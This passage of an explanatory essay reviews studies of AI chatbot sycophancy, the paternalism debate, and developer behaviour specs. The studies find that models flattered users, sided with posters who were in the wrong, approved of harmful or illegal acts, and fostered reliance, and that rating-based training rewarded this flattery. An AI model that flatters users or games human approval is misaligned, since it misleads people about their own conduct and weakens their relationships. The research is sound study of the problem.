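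Training also made the models' answers more sycophantic by 0.50 points, more relationship-seeking by 0.63 and more specific by 0.46, as graded by another language model on a scale from 1 to 10. Kirk and colleagues estimate that, for answers of the same length, one more point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, one of sycophancy with 2.3, and one of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying the changes by these values gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. This rough calculation suggests that people mostly rewarded a real improvement in specificity, but also rewarded flattery.

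Participants favoured methods that ask people what they want or let them rate answers when asked which they would accept. These methods averaged 74 out of 100 across usefulness, comfort and autonomy, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Using a person's chat history scored in between, because people found it useful but felt it reduced their autonomy.

The study also gives some evidence about how quickly stated preferences change. Participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still described their preferences, although their use of chatbots had increased greatly. People tend to agree with their own earlier words, however, and 47% made edits, mostly small ones.

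Kirk and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost exactly. But even when given a participant's actual conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing a model for the average person but poor at showing whether it suits an individual.

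### Siding with the user

Flattery has a more direct effect when people ask whether they have behaved badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do.

They took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues also used, all by people voters had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top Reddit reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

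A model that guessed at random would also have sided with about half of these posters, so the 51% could reflect either flattery or poor judgement. The results on general requests for advice are more informative. People approved of the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a side. The models approved 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points more, or 87% of the time.

The models also approved of 47% of actions that were harmful, deceptive or illegal, again counting only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it clearly approved of about a tenth of all the statements. The tests included GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have since replaced, so the rates may have changed.

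Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit voters had found them at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

After the real discussions, people whose chatbot had sided with them felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering advice.

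Yet people rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Telling them the advice came from an AI lowered their trust but didn't protect them from its influence. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Criticism may have made people readier to apologise while flattery did little. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but participants had less at stake in them.

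### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Both of their chatbots used GPT-4o. One was instructed to support the user's views, while the other's answers went through a second pass that removed any approving language.

In a test with 1,099 participants, people who had a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's view less, than people who talked to a neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect reported in *Science* came from the critical chatbot, although the two studies measured different things, and someone can see the other side and still not want to apologise.

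The longer-term effects were subtler. In a three-week study with 1,364 Americans, those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. People with the flattering version became almost as inclined to take such problems to it as to their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version (*d* = 0.20), but they spent no less time with others.

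Ibrahim and colleagues explain this by suggesting that users compare their friends with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, so friends no longer seemed especially understanding. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations between answers, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

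In a separate study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### What a good rating can hide

These studies suggest two ways a sincere rating can mislead an agent that uses it as a reward. In the first, the person would correct her own rating if asked later. Suppose a company compares a warm chatbot with a plainer, more accurate one, and users value the extra accuracy at 6 points. If they value warmth at 11 points in the first conversation and 4 in the twentieth, as in the four-week trial, the warm chatbot wins by 5 points at first but loses by 2 a month later. Training on early ratings would pick the chatbot that people come to like less.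 Collecting ratings for longer would fix this.

In the second case, waiting doesn't help, because the person never sees the harm the chatbot did. Someone who doesn't apologise to her sister can't compare the result with the reconciliation she might have had. If her friends begin to seem less understanding, she has no reason to blame the chatbot, and she may use it more often and rate it more highly. Her later ratings would then reinforce the mistake. Only a comparison with people who used a different chatbot can reveal this harm, and one person's feedback can't provide that.

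### Is it paternalistic to withhold flattery?

Both papers on flattery propose that someone other than the user should limit it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that giving users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. Many people will find this condescending. Most participants chose the flattering chatbot after trying two alternatives, and some of them may have wanted comfort more than judgement. Adults are free to confide in a friend who always takes their side. The measured harms are also modest, and a fifth of a point in satisfaction is a weak reason to overrule millions of people's choices. Whoever overrules them also needs a standard of good conduct, which in the *Science* study came from Reddit voters. A chatbot that urges users to see the other person's side would not help someone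 leaving an abusive partner.

This objection is strongest when the user knows what she is getting. If she asks for encouragement before an interview, a chatbot that lists her weaknesses has ignored a reasonable request. But the participants who described a flattering chatbot as objective didn't know they were being flattered. They had asked for an opinion on their conduct and received one that would have been favourable whatever they had done. An honest answer would have respected their request and left them free to ignore it.

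A company also doesn't override anybody's choice by leaving thumbs-up ratings out of its training. It has to give the chatbot some default manner, and a default that maximises approval influences people as much as any other. The choice is harder when someone knowingly wants constant agreement and it slowly harms her. The company then has to weigh her present choice against a future she may not foresee, as Alice's assistant did when she ordered fast food. The trials don't settle how much weight each deserves.

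### What developers ask of their chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish and occasionally revise documents that set out how their models should behave. The late 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing. A user's opinion may affect the tone of an answer but not its facts, and someone who asks for feedback should get real criticism. The assistant should also support users' relationships with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

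Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise rejects flattery and engagement for its own sake. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer can rely on Claude for finished code if she doesn't want to learn to write it herself. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, but should also care whether she has other support in her life. Under both documents, the assistant should respect people's right to make their own decisions and avoid lecturing them.

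OpenAI's rule about facts is easier to check than Anthropic's test, because a tester can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. Anthropic's test covers more situations, including ones its writers didn't foresee, but the chatbot has to guess what a person would think on reflection, often from a few messages. Like Kleinberg's model, the test relies on people's considered opinions, which can be wrong.

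Written rules don't guarantee that a chatbot will behave as intended. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Checking conversations one at a time wouldn't be enough either. A person who is less satisfied with her friends after three weeks of using a chatbot may have had 12 pleasant conversations with it, none of which would seem harmful to a reviewer.
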